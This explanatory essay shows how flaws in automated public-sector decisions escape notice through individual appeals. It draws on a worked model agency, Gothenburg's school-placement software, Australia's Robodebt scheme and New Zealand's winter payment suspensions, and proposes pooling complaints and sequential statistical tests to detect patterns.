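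The average of two files per reviewer is also misleading. If the agency assigns appeals at random, about three of the 25 reviewers will get no files from the affected group and about seven will get only one. The others will probably see theirs weeks or months apart, among many files unaffected by the flaw. Hiring more reviewers would make the pattern harder to see. With 50 reviewers, each would get ten files, and on average only one would come from the affected group.

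If the flaw had instead granted benefits to 1,000 people who did not qualify, the reviewers would probably see none of those cases.

### Inside one review

Suppose a reviewer is checking the agency's decision to refuse a self-employed mother because her income is over the limit. Her file contains her accounts, her childcare receipts and the software's calculation. A careful reviewer notices that nobody subtracted the childcare costs, corrects the figure and grants the claim. The obvious explanation is that someone forgot to enter the receipts. A less careful reviewer checks that her income matches her accounts, accepts the software's calculation and confirms the refusal. Neither has any reason to check how the software handles other self-employed parents.

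The first reviewer's explanation is wrong but reasonable. Of the agency's 4,000 wrong decisions, 3,000 are one-offs and 1,000 have a common cause, so a reviewer who assumes that a wrong decision is a one-off will be right three times out of four.

Now suppose the reviewer learns of a second wrong decision, which also concerns a self-employed parent with childcare costs. Such parents make up 1% of the agency's files. If the software treats them like everybody else, about 1% of wrong decisions will concern them. If the software has a flaw that affects them all, they will account for 1,000 of the 4,000 wrong decisions, or 25%. The match is therefore 25 times as likely if there is a common cause. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the original odds by that ratio:

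**odds of a common cause = 1/3 × 25%/1% = 25/3, or about 8 to 1**

The match between the two files raises the probability of a common cause from 25% to about 89%. Neither file would prove much by itself, and only someone who compares them can see the match.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer already had self-employment and childcare costs in mind. Real files record so many things that two unrelated files may well have something unusual in common. If the first file has ten features that each occur in 1% of cases, an unrelated file will share at least one of them about 10% of the time. A reviewer who checks all ten should therefore multiply the odds of a common cause by only two or three, which leaves its probability at around a half. A third wrong decision with the same feature would be much stronger evidence, because by then the reviewer would know which feature to look for.

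In the model agency, a typical reviewer finds eight wrong decisions a year, two of which come from the affected group. If the reviewer remembers the first of those two when the second arrives, they may spot the flaw. Otherwise, the evidence stays divided among 25 reviewers. Pooling the agency's appeals would put all 50 files in one place.

### School places in Gothenburg

In Gothenburg, parents compared the cases. On 30 April 2020 the city government, Göteborgs Stad, published its decisions on school places for the autumn, which it said covered about 12,000 pupils. Staff had previously allocated the places with spreadsheets. One parent, Kronblad, had expected her son to go to the lower secondary school that had taken the children from his primary school for more than a decade, but he got a place elsewhere.

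That evening she began hearing from other parents. The children in her son's class had places at eight different schools, and four children who lived metres apart in the same block had places at four different schools. The parents at first thought only their school was affected, but then learned that the city had sent about a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, to schools across the river.

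Swedish law gives children the school their parents choose unless that would deprive another child of a place at a nearby school. When there are too few places, children who live closer have priority, and a city that ranks them by distance must measure the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software used the straight-line distance, which made schools across a wide river look close. It also gave too little weight to parents' choices and had the wrong addresses for some schools.

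An error in how software measures distance would be hard to see in one file. Suppose a school has one place left. Anna lives across the river, 1 km away in a straight line but 7 km by road. Björn lives 2 km away on the school's side. The software measures in a straight line and gives the place to Anna, and Björn's file shows that it went to a child who lived closer. A reviewer would discover the mistake only by asking how the software measured distance. Björn then takes a place at another school and displaces a third child, whose file may have nothing to do with the river.

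This chain of displacements also makes the errors hard to correct one at a time. To give Björn his place, the city would have to move Anna or find an extra seat. In an article for FEPS (2025), Kronblad writes that every error "was multiplied several times over" and that a decision may depend on a faulty one five steps away.

In May 2020 Kronblad sued the city, asking the court to rule the code unlawful rather than to move her son. Such a ruling would have forced the city to allocate all the places again. She had asked the city for the code in about 20 emails and never received it. Her evidence was a statistical analysis of the actual placements, from which she worked out how the software must have ranked the children.

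The city replied that officials had made the decisions and the software had only supported them. This mattered because Swedish municipalities could not legally fully automate such decisions until July 2022. The administrative court ruled that Kronblad had to disprove the city's account and that her analysis was not enough. It did not ask the city for the code. Kronblad argued on appeal that the city should bear the burden of proof because only the city had access to the evidence, but the appeal court refused to hear the case.

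While Kronblad was trying to take the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, the city's own auditors published a report that supported her on the main points. They criticised the school authority for ignoring warnings from head teachers and the software's developers about straight-line distances. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021), the press release on that year's audits, shows that the compulsory-school board was one of two city boards to receive formal criticism, which the auditors reserve for especially serious failings. Kronblad submitted the auditors' report as new evidence, but the court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons.

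Some families did get a remedy. In early summer 2020 the authority admitted that it had broken the city's rule that pupils of this age should live no more than about 8 km from school, and it offered to put things right for 450 children whose places were farther away. The offer covered many cases at once, but it was based on how far children had to travel, so a child whom the straight-line calculation had wrongly sent 6 km away would not have qualified. Kronblad writes in her article that about 700 of the affected children spent all their lower secondary years at the wrong school, and in her book chapter she gives the number as "several hundred".

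Pressure may also have affected who got help. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), a press release about an outside review of the placements, reports that parents, managers and politicians had exerted improper influence. The release does not establish that any families gained from this.

In its action plan, Göteborgs Stad promised that the rules for later years would follow the school law more clearly. That would help the next group of children but would not move those already in the wrong schools.

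In later research, Kronblad and her colleagues Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring tried to explain why nobody corrected such a simple error. The software used no machine learning, and anyone who looked at a map could understand the problem. They concluded that institutions had made the software impenetrable. The school authority disregarded warnings and withheld the code, and the courts applied rules of evidence designed for decisions by people. Kronblad was also the plaintiff, so her account of the city's motives calls for some caution, but the auditors confirmed the distance error.

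### Trusting the computer's answer

The Gothenburg authority's rules required staff to refer any decision that went against a parent's wishes to a supervisor, but staff did not do so, and the person who formally made those decisions had never seen them. Staff made only a few spot checks before the results went out. According to the auditors, the authority worried that administrators might be tempted to change individual placements.

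Kronblad calls this "blind faith" in a system that the authority did not understand. A more sympathetic explanation is that changing one child's place could take away another's, and the outside review suggests that pressure from well-connected people was a real danger. An authority could reasonably forbid staff to change individual results, but it would then have even more reason to examine the results as a whole before publishing them.

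Reviewers may also defer to software because they lack the knowledge or authority to overrule it. In Arkansas, senior officials testified that they could not explain the home-care algorithm, so a reviewer there would have struggled to say why its answer was wrong. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that people who check automated decisions are held responsible for them but have no power over the system. He gives the example of content moderators, who work through strict checklists and mainly see posts that software has selected. His article is an opinion piece and does not measure how often reviewers defer, but his example shows how software can control both the answer and which cases are reviewed.

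Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, labelled 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those labels were false, according to Psyche. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the fraud findings were still false. Human involvement seems to have helped a great deal, unless staff were handling easier cases. The figures don't show how many of the remaining errors came from staff deferring to the computer and how many were their own mistakes.

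In the model agency, reviewers' deference to the software does little extra harm on appeal, because most of the affected group never appeals. If reviewers trust the software so much that they uphold half of the wrong refusals that the affected group appeals, 25 people win and 975 remain wronged. Without any deference, 950 would remain wronged.

Deference matters more when officials sign off every decision before it takes effect, because an official then sees every affected case. If 100 officials share the agency's work, each will see about ten of the 1,000 affected cases a year. If they catch the error one time in five, together they will correct 200 cases and approve the other 800. Even an official who catches all ten will probably regard them as separate corrections.

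Making reviewers more independent would not necessarily make them more accurate. Psyche cites research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which suggests that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Meehl's work concerned statistical predictions and clinicians' judgements, which is a different task from checking whether a program has applied a legal rule correctly. But review could still add errors if most appeals are against correct decisions. Suppose only 20 of 500 appeals concern wrong decisions, and reviewers mistakenly reverse 10% of the other 480. They will create 48 errors and can correct at most 20.

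### Reading an appeal as a complaint about the system

A reviewer doesn't have to treat an appeal as a question about one person. Psyche distinguishes between a claim that the decision got *my* facts wrong and a claim that the system deciding my case doesn't work properly. Read as the second kind of claim, the self-employed mother's appeal is evidence about the software, and the agency's answer should cover everyone it treated the same way.

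The essay supports this second reading but expresses doubt that lawsuits are the best way to pursue it. People appeal to improve their own position, so their complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture. For instance, a student whose predicted grade is too high won't complain. The essay therefore recommends compulsory audits or an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints. Kronblad agrees that courts should be able to examine the code as well as single decisions, but she has more confidence in courts than the essay expresses. She wants the authority that uses the software to bear the burden of proof.

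English law already allows courts to examine the rules of a whole decision-making process instead of what officials did in one case. *Judicial Review of Automated Administrative Decision-making* (Gontarz, 2023) describes this as "systemic review". The approach goes back to a 2004 case about the asylum system. Its supporters argue that it suits automated decisions because the mistake often lies in the system's design, which a court may never examine if it looks at only one result.

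Gontarz also points out that courts exist to settle disputes, and that judges may lack the expertise to evaluate software or the authority to rule on policy. He concludes that Polish administrative courts have no power to conduct such reviews. He would have a specialist body assess the systems, with courts checking only that body's decisions. A complaint about a system can also fail for lack of evidence, as Kronblad's did in Gothenburg. She could not obtain the code, and the court would not accept a pattern in the results as proof.

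An agency doesn't need a court's permission to investigate its own software. In the model agency, reviewers reverse 200 wrong decisions a year, 50 of them from the affected group. If the agency picked successful appeals at random and had an expert trace the cause of each one, it would find the flaw after about four examinations on average. At the assumed price of $100,000 per examination, that would cost about $400,000, compared with the $1 million at stake for the affected group.

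If the flaw were rare and affected only 40 people, two of them would appeal, and the agency would need about 50 examinations on average to find it. It would spend about $5 million to correct errors worth $40,000. No agency could afford to investigate every appeal this way, so it needs a cheaper way to choose which ones to pursue.

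## Why successful appeals did not stop Robodebt

The agency in the model lacked the resources to trace the cause of every successful appeal. In Australia, members of an independent tribunal did this work for the government, tracing hundreds of appeals to the same cause and recording their findings. The government corrected the debts in those cases but kept using the same method on everyone else for about three more years.

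From 2015 to 2020, the scheme popularly known as Robodebt demanded money back from welfare recipients who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The Department of Human Services ran it, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. Much of the public evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes.

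### How averaging created debts

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, sometimes a whole year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Robodebt's software compared the employer's total with the earnings the person had declared, and the scheme sent the person a letter with instructions to go online and explain any discrepancy. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period.

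Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $13,000 in all (sums in this section are in Australian dollars). She then loses her job, spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. The software divides her earnings by the 26 fortnights in the year:

**$13,000 / 26 = $500 per fortnight**

She now appears to have hidden $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, a total of $6,500. Suppose for simplicity that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The department would conclude it had overpaid her by $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 altogether. The scheme's 10% "recovery fee" would bring the bill to $2,860, although she owes nothing.

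If she had earned $500 every fortnight that year, the average would have been correct. The method gave wrong results when earnings varied, as they often do for people who move in and out of casual work. Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that data the departments already held contradicted the assumption of steady incomes.

Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often when the person agreed that the figure was right. They had reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and asking employers for details when necessary. In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. It now expected recipients to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months.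 Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would average most people's earnings. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) gives the number of reviews under each version of the scheme. The last column of the table shows what officials in at least one of the two departments had available around the time each version began.

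| Version of the scheme | Reviews | Share of total | Latest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2017 | 220,439 | 19% | In-house legal advice, late 2014 |
| From early 2017 | 681,292 | 59% | Widespread public complaints; a tribunal ruling in March |
| From October 2018 | 247,459 | 22% | Draft advice from an outside law firm, August 2018 |

About four-fifths of the 1.15 million reviews therefore came after the problem was public. Not every review produced a debt. Carney puts the number of legally unfounded debts at 794,000, raised against 526,000 people.

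### What the tribunal decided

Someone who disputed a debt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could set aside the department's decision and make its own. The tribunal heard welfare cases in two tiers. At the first tier, a member heard the applicant in private, usually without anyone from the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask for a fresh hearing at the second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its reasons.

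Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it, so 79% of the decisions that took a position went against the method. These counts come from *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), a judge's speech that draws on the Royal Commission's findings. A minister's statement to Parliament, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives 424 adverse decisions.

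There was about one decision against the department for every 1,800 debts. Other people may have cleared their debts before reaching the tribunal by finding old payslips. But to appeal to the tribunal, people needed some idea of what the department had done, and its debt notices did not explain the calculation.

In the 114 decisions that went the other way, the tribunal accepted that averaging was appropriate in the circumstances. These decisions were not necessarily mistakes, as it might have been for someone with a steady wage. Some members might also have decided differently if they had known what their colleagues were saying.

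Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal and later wrote the 2026 article, made the most important of the adverse rulings on 8 March 2017. It was the first of five in which he found the method unlawful. Before deciding, he used a legal power to require the department to answer specific questions of law, and he invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and the written submissions it sent left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

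Carney set the debt decision aside. He held that an average calculated from tax records was not enough to prove an overpayment, and so could not create a debt in law. His reasoning applied to every debt based on averaging alone. The reviewers in the model agency saw only a wrong answer and had to guess whether it had a wider cause, but anyone who read Carney's decision would have known the cause after one case.

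The department also had time to deal with the ruling before it restarted the online system. It had paused the system in January 2017 to fix problems and did not resume until after April, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme.

The department treated each tribunal ruling against it as applying only to that case. It did what the member ordered, obtained other evidence of the person's earnings, and went on averaging other people's earnings. It argued, correctly, that not every member had rejected the method, but disagreement among members was a good reason to seek an authoritative answer. The department's lawyers had also concluded that the adverse decisions contained no error of law, which is hard to reconcile with carrying on as if those decisions were wrong.

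### Where the rulings stopped

A ruling in one case could help anybody else only if other people could read it, later tribunal members took it into account, somebody asked a higher body to settle the question, and officials passed it up to those who could change the scheme. In Robodebt, each of these steps failed.

Because the rulings were unpublished, someone disputing a debt in 2018 could not look up Carney's decision and quote it, and neither could a journalist. His reasoning seems to have had more effect once it was public. After leaving the tribunal, Carney published an article criticising averaging on legal grounds. Another member relied on it when ruling against the method, and in mid-2018 the Department of Human Services referred that ruling to the Department of Social Services. The ruling and the article together prompted Social Services to ask a law firm, Clayton Utz, whether averaging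 was lawful.

The Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 now requires significant rulings to be published, but an agency can still decline to follow a published ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives a recent example involving income apportionment, a practice separate from Robodebt. In August 2024 the tribunal published a decision that cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating some debts. In October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation of the law instead.

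Precedent was also weak because a first-tier decision settled only the case in question, so another member could decide an almost identical case the other way the next day. Members could still have been persuaded by their colleagues' reasoning if someone had shown it to them. Kyrou explains that the government's rules on fair conduct in litigation, known as model litigant obligations, required the department to alert the tribunal to Carney's decision in later cases. The department did not do so. But the tribunal had copies of all its own decisions, and Holmes counted it among the institutions that had failed to hinder the scheme.

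A second-tier hearing would have avoided both problems, because the department would have had to defend averaging and the tribunal would normally have published its decision. But people who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department never appealed any of the 431 decisions against it. It could have done so without first finding a legal error, since the second tier considered the whole case afresh. The two departments had even agreed to consider, when deciding whether to appeal, whether an important point of law needed clarifying.

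A May 2018 recommendation advised against appealing because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and risk undermining the whole approach. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission concluded that the Department of Social Services "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed if people had known the content and number of the decisions.

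The government also had a financial reason to lose individual appeals quietly rather than risk a public loss that could threaten the scheme's savings. When it refunded the debts, the average refund was about $1,960. If the 431 successful applicants had similar sums at stake, conceding all their cases would have cost less than $1 million. The government expected the first round of reviews alone to save $1.1 billion, so it could afford to keep losing such cases for years.

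Internal reporting was the last safeguard. Under the departments' arrangements, Human Services had to refer to Social Services any tribunal decision that raised a significant legal or policy issue or was likely to attract media attention. The adverse rulings met these criteria, but Social Services seems to have taken little interest in them until mid-2018. The law also required the Social Services Secretary, the official in charge, to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The Royal Commission found that this was impossible because nobody had told the Secretary about the adverse ones. It also found that neither department had a system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions as a group.

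Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, told the Royal Commission that she had never read the 2017 ruling. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, she explained that the tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year and her branch of 400 people could not read them all. Her explanation has some merit, because the adverse decisions on averaging came to about 60 a year, or roughly one in 200, and someone who read only a sample could easily have missed them.

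But nobody needed to study all 13,000 decisions in depth. If a clerk spent ten minutes on each, recording only who won and why, the year's decisions would take about 2,170 hours, a little more than one full-time job in a branch of 400. By the end of the first year, the clerk would have a list of about 60 cases with "averaging" recorded as the reason.

### Officials who already knew

Noticing the pattern might not have been enough to make the government stop, because some of the right people already knew of doubts about the scheme's legality. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and a policy adviser made the same point. In February 2015, a paper for ministers said that the proposal would need a change in legislation. By March, the version prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and said that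 no legislation was necessary. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan had fundamentally changed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, though it examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018.

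The Ombudsman's investigation is the strongest evidence that bad faith explains why Robodebt continued, because the investigation examined the whole scheme and still failed to stop it. When his office asked about legality, Social Services sent a new in-house opinion supporting averaging as a last resort and left out the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but said, incorrectly, that the process had changed since then. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme's rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Ministers and officials then quoted his report to anyone who questioned the scheme.

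Deception was only part of the reason for that result. Holmes found the departments' explanation unconvincing on its face, and the Ombudsman had chosen not to raise the legal question in his report. Human Services staff had also contributed a good deal to the report's text. A file of tribunal rulings would have given the Ombudsman independent evidence to weigh against the departments' assurances. Carney had made his first ruling a month earlier.

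Better pattern detection would not have helped against someone who already knew what it would show and wanted to hide it. Even a clear warning had little effect. In August 2018, Social Services received draft advice from Clayton Utz that the law did not permit officials to work out a person's benefit by averaging their annual earnings. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it, and reviews under the next version of the scheme began two months later.

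Yet the officials who misled others did so because they needed their cooperation. The scheme depended on Cabinet approving it, the Ombudsman clearing it, staff administering it and thousands of people paying. Bundy, by her own account, had not read the 2014 advice either and assumed that somebody had resolved the legal question. If the tribunal had regularly published a count of its rulings against averaging, that assumption would have been hard to maintain. The count would also have been much harder to withhold than a single legal opinion, because the tribunal could have produced it without the departments' help.

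An internal count might have achieved less. SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that a Public Service Commission taskforce found 97 breaches by 12 current and former officials. It held Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services, responsible for 12 of them, including failing to ensure that officials sought legal advice and creating a culture that prevented people from raising problems properly. In a department like that, officials could have shelved a clerk's list of 60 lost cases, as they did the draft advice.

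Bad faith therefore explains much about how the scheme began and why some officials defended it. It doesn't explain why the departments' concealment worked for so long when a tribunal was regularly ruling against them. The better explanation is that the tribunal's decisions were not published and the departments did not appeal them.

### How the courts ended the scheme

In 2019 two people, Masterton and Amato, asked the Federal Court to review their debts. A court case was much harder for the government to keep quiet than a first-tier hearing, and a judge could rule on whether averaging was legal. That March, government lawyers advised Human Services that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt, because her income had not been steady.

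The department could either defend averaging and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt from other evidence, reduce it to nothing and hope that the case would end. It chose to recalculate. It had taken the same approach at the tribunal, correcting individual debts without changing the method. If every applicant had accepted a corrected debt and dropped the case, the Federal Court might never have considered averaging.

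But the lawyers had also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, and the department agreed. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady over the same period. Carney had reached much the same conclusion two and a half years earlier. The government then settled Amato's case, and on 27 November 2019 the court declared, as part of the settlement, that averaged income could not establish a debt. Eight days earlier, the minister had announced that the government would stop raising debts from averaged income alone.

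The litigation thus succeeded without a contested judgment. Its main effect was to make the government seek legal advice that it could not ignore. A single applicant could rarely justify the expense of a Federal Court case over a debt of about $2,000. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider the funding of legal aid commissions and community legal centres, and singled out their public interest work during the scheme.

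Stopping new debts did not help people who had already paid. On the day of the minister's announcement, recipients began a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. They argued, among other things, that the government had unjustly enriched itself by keeping money it had no right to. Because the lawsuit combined hundreds of thousands of claims, the government could not end it by cancelling a single debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on unjust enrichment.

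Soon afterwards the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, and Carney puts the total repaid or written off at $1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. A further settlement in 2025 cost $548.5 million and, by Carney's count, brought the total to $2.4 billion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes the Federal Court's view that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing to a court if it disagreed with them.

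The refunds went to everyone affected, including people who had never complained, and there were nearly 900 refunds for every tribunal decision against the government. Some of the people refunded had probably been paid too much benefit. By then the government could not easily tell who they were, because it had demanded the money without first finding out what each person had earned.

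## Finding patterns in complaints, appeals and staff reports

Some of the officials behind Robodebt tried to hide the pattern from others. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) had no obvious reason to do that in 2026, but a warning from its staff still took 15 weeks to reach its leaders.

New Zealand gives pensioners a Winter Energy Payment to help with heating, whatever their income. Some pensioners also get payments that depend on their circumstances, such as an allowance for the costs of a disability. From March 2026 a new law required the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) to check those circumstances every year and to suspend payments to people who didn't reply in time. The ministry intended the winter payment to continue for these people, but nobody wrote that exemption into the law. Pensioners who missed the deadline for a disability allowance check therefore lost their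 heating money too.

Winter payments began on 28 April, and on 30 April a staff member asked why some had stopped. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that more questions followed from staff, clients and MPs' offices. According to MSD's internal review, *Winter Energy Payments and Confirming your Circumstances*, quoted in the Otago Daily Times, the ministry replied for three months that the system was operating as the legislation intended, "which was technically correct". It treated the questions as individual concerns and saw no wider pattern. Senior leaders heard about the problem on 13 August.

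MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) puts the number of people affected at 16,270, including some on veterans' pensions. The ministry had first counted 14,862 and then found two groups it had missed. (The Otago Daily Times gives 16,720, probably because somebody swapped two digits.)

The ministry's standard reply was accurate for anyone who had missed the deadline, which made the problem harder to find. A reviewer who checked such a person's file against the law would have approved the suspension, as would an independent auditor who started from the law and the evidence. An appeal would probably have failed. These suspensions were wrong only because they conflicted with what the ministry had meant the law to do.

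The ministry didn't need statistics to notice the problem either. According to the review, officials left the exemption out because they assumed that the new checks would not affect pensioners' winter payments. The first query about a payment lost this way contradicted that assumption, but different officials were apparently answering the queries. If the policy team had been sent a running list of stopped winter payments, it might have recognized the mistake in May.

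Finding the cause took a little longer than finding the pattern. According to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment*, the prime minister at first blamed an IT problem, while the social development minister blamed an omission in the policy. The second explanation was right. The software followed the law, so programmers looking for a bug would not have found one.

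### How to pool reports

The review recommended better monitoring of complaints after a new policy takes effect, among other changes. One way to do this has five steps:

1. Staff record every report, whether it arrives as an appeal, a complaint, a letter from an MP or a question from a colleague. They note features of the case, such as the type of payment, the reason for the decision, the software version and the person's circumstances.
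2. They group reports that share a feature or a combination of features.
3. They compare each group's share of the reports with its share of all decisions.
4. They test whether the difference is bigger than chance would usually produce.
5. An expert opens a few files from any group that stands out and traces the cause.

The first step has to include reports that the agency rejected, because reviewers may not recognise the errors. In New Zealand, the law let the ministry stop the winter payment of anyone who missed the deadline, so a list of upheld complaints would probably have left those people out. When reviewers do recognise the errors, counting only successful appeals gives a stronger signal. In the model agency, the affected group accounts for 25% of successful appeals (50 of 200) but only 10% of all appeals (50 of 500).

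The third step is easy to skip, but a raw count of complaints is hard to interpret without it. For example, 40 out of 100 complaints coming from pensioners is worrying if pensioners receive 5% of the decisions, but unremarkable if they receive 40%.

Pooling also makes the last step cheaper. If the model agency traced successful appeals chosen at random, it would need about four expert examinations, at $100,000 each, to find its flaw. It should need only one if it first notices that self-employed parents with childcare costs are filing far more than their share of appeals.

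Many complaint systems stop at handling individual complaints. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau built its complaint service around individual cases. It forwards a complaint about a mortgage, for example, to the lender, which replies to the customer about that mortgage alone. The bureau has also published complaints and used them to decide which firms to examine, but the published entries don't show how many customers each lender has.

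The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US health agencies run together, emphasizes patterns over individual cases. Patients, health workers and manufacturers report illnesses that follow a vaccination, and scientists look for illnesses that turn up more often than expected. A single report doesn't get the patient treatment or establish that the vaccine caused the illness, but it becomes useful when scientists compare it with others. A benefits agency has to look for patterns and also resolve each complaint, because the person who complained still needs the right payment.

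### What a group's share of reports can prove

A group may file many reports because it suffers many errors, or because its members are quick to complain. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out how much an agency can conclude when it can't fully separate these two causes.

In the model agency, the affected group receives 1% of decisions and files 10% of appeals, so it is over-represented by a factor of 10. Call this factor B. It means that people in the group are ten times as likely to appeal as the average applicant. Now suppose that for every error it suffers, the group files at most b times as many appeals as the average. A readiness to appeal can then explain a factor of b at most, and a higher rate of error must explain the rest. The *relative risk*, which is the group's error rate divided by the average error rate, therefore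 has a minimum:

**relative risk ≥ B/b**

If b is 5, the group's risk is at least 10/5, or twice the average. This holds even if its members complain five times as readily as other people.

The true relative risk in the model agency is much higher, at 25, because the group's decisions are all wrong and the average error rate is 4%. The group files 50 appeals for 1,000 errors, or 0.05 per error. The agency as a whole receives 500 appeals for 4,000 errors, or 0.125 per error. Its rate is higher because 300 of those appeals are against correct decisions. The group therefore files 0.4 times as many appeals per error as the average, and 10/0.4 = 25.

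A real agency could not do that last calculation, because it would not know how many errors it had made. It could instead use the formula to work out how large b would have to be to explain the pattern on its own, which here is 10. An official who thinks nothing is wrong has to believe that self-employed parents complain ten times as readily per error as everybody else, which seems unlikely unless somebody is organising them. The 10 is approximate, because there could by chance have been 40 or 60 appeals instead of 50.

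Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the group's actual error rate, given some idea of how often people appeal. If a is the share of the group that appeals, t the share of wronged people who appeal and f the share of correctly treated people who do, then:

**error rate = (a − f)/(t − f)**

In the affected group, 5% of people appeal. Across the agency, about 0.3% of people with correct decisions appeal (300 out of 96,000). If 5% of wronged people appeal, the formula correctly gives an error rate of 100%. If the agency wrongly assumed that 10% of wronged people appeal, it would get (5 − 0.3)/(10 − 0.3), or about 48%. That estimate is far too low, but it is still high enough that any agency would investigate.

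### Testing as the reports arrive

If an agency waits until the end of the year to analyse its appeals, a flaw can continue all year. But if it runs an ordinary statistical test every week, the test will eventually raise a false alarm, by chance, about a group that has no real problem. Dai and colleagues use *sequential* tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the agency checks.

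Their tests check whether there is enough evidence to reject the claim that a group's share of reports is at most B times its share of decisions. One works like a series of bets. The following version is simpler than theirs, which adjusts the size of the bets as reports come in.

Suppose the model agency sets B at 2 and watches self-employed parents with childcare costs. If the claim is true, they file at most 2% of appeals. A tester starts with an imaginary $1. Whenever an appeal comes from the group, the tester multiplies the money by 1.98, and whenever it comes from anybody else, by 0.98. If the group files exactly 2% of appeals, the average multiplier is:

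**0.02 × 1.98 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 1**

The bets are then fair, and if the group files less than 2%, the tester loses money on average. In either case, a theorem called Ville's inequality shows that the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is no more than 1 in 20. The agency can therefore check the tester's total after every appeal, raise an alarm if it reaches $20, and keep the risk of a false alarm to no more than 5%.

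Since the affected group actually files 10% of appeals, a typical run of ten appeals multiplies the money by 1.98 × 0.98⁹, or about 1.65. The tester reaches $20 after about 60 appeals, or six weeks' worth.

In practice, the agency doesn't know which group to watch. If it ran 100 such tests at once, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would expect some false alarms. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. With 100 groups, each test is allowed a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, so the tester has to reach $2,000.

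| Groups watched | Money needed for an alarm | Appeals before a typical alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | 60 | 6 weeks |
| 100 | $2,000 | 152 | 16 weeks |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | 244 | 25 weeks |

The correction delays the alarm only slightly because the money grows exponentially. Watching a hundred times as many groups takes about 92 more appeals. With 100 groups, the flaw would cause wrong decisions for about 300 people before the alarm, if appeals arrive promptly.

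Stronger evidence takes longer to gather. An alarm at B = 2 proves a higher risk only if the group files fewer than twice as many appeals per error as the average. If the agency set B at 5 to allow for more complaining, it would need about 369 appeals, or nearly nine months. Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low B and raising it, and note that the agency can reuse the same reports.

Flaws that affect small groups are harder to detect. If the flaw affected only 40 people, two of them would appeal each year. The group would still be over-represented by a factor of 10, but the same betting rule, with 100 groups and B at 2, would need nearly eight years of appeals to detect the flaw. Even the best choice of bet would need more than four years. A caseworker who happened to read both files could notice the flaw sooner.

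### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

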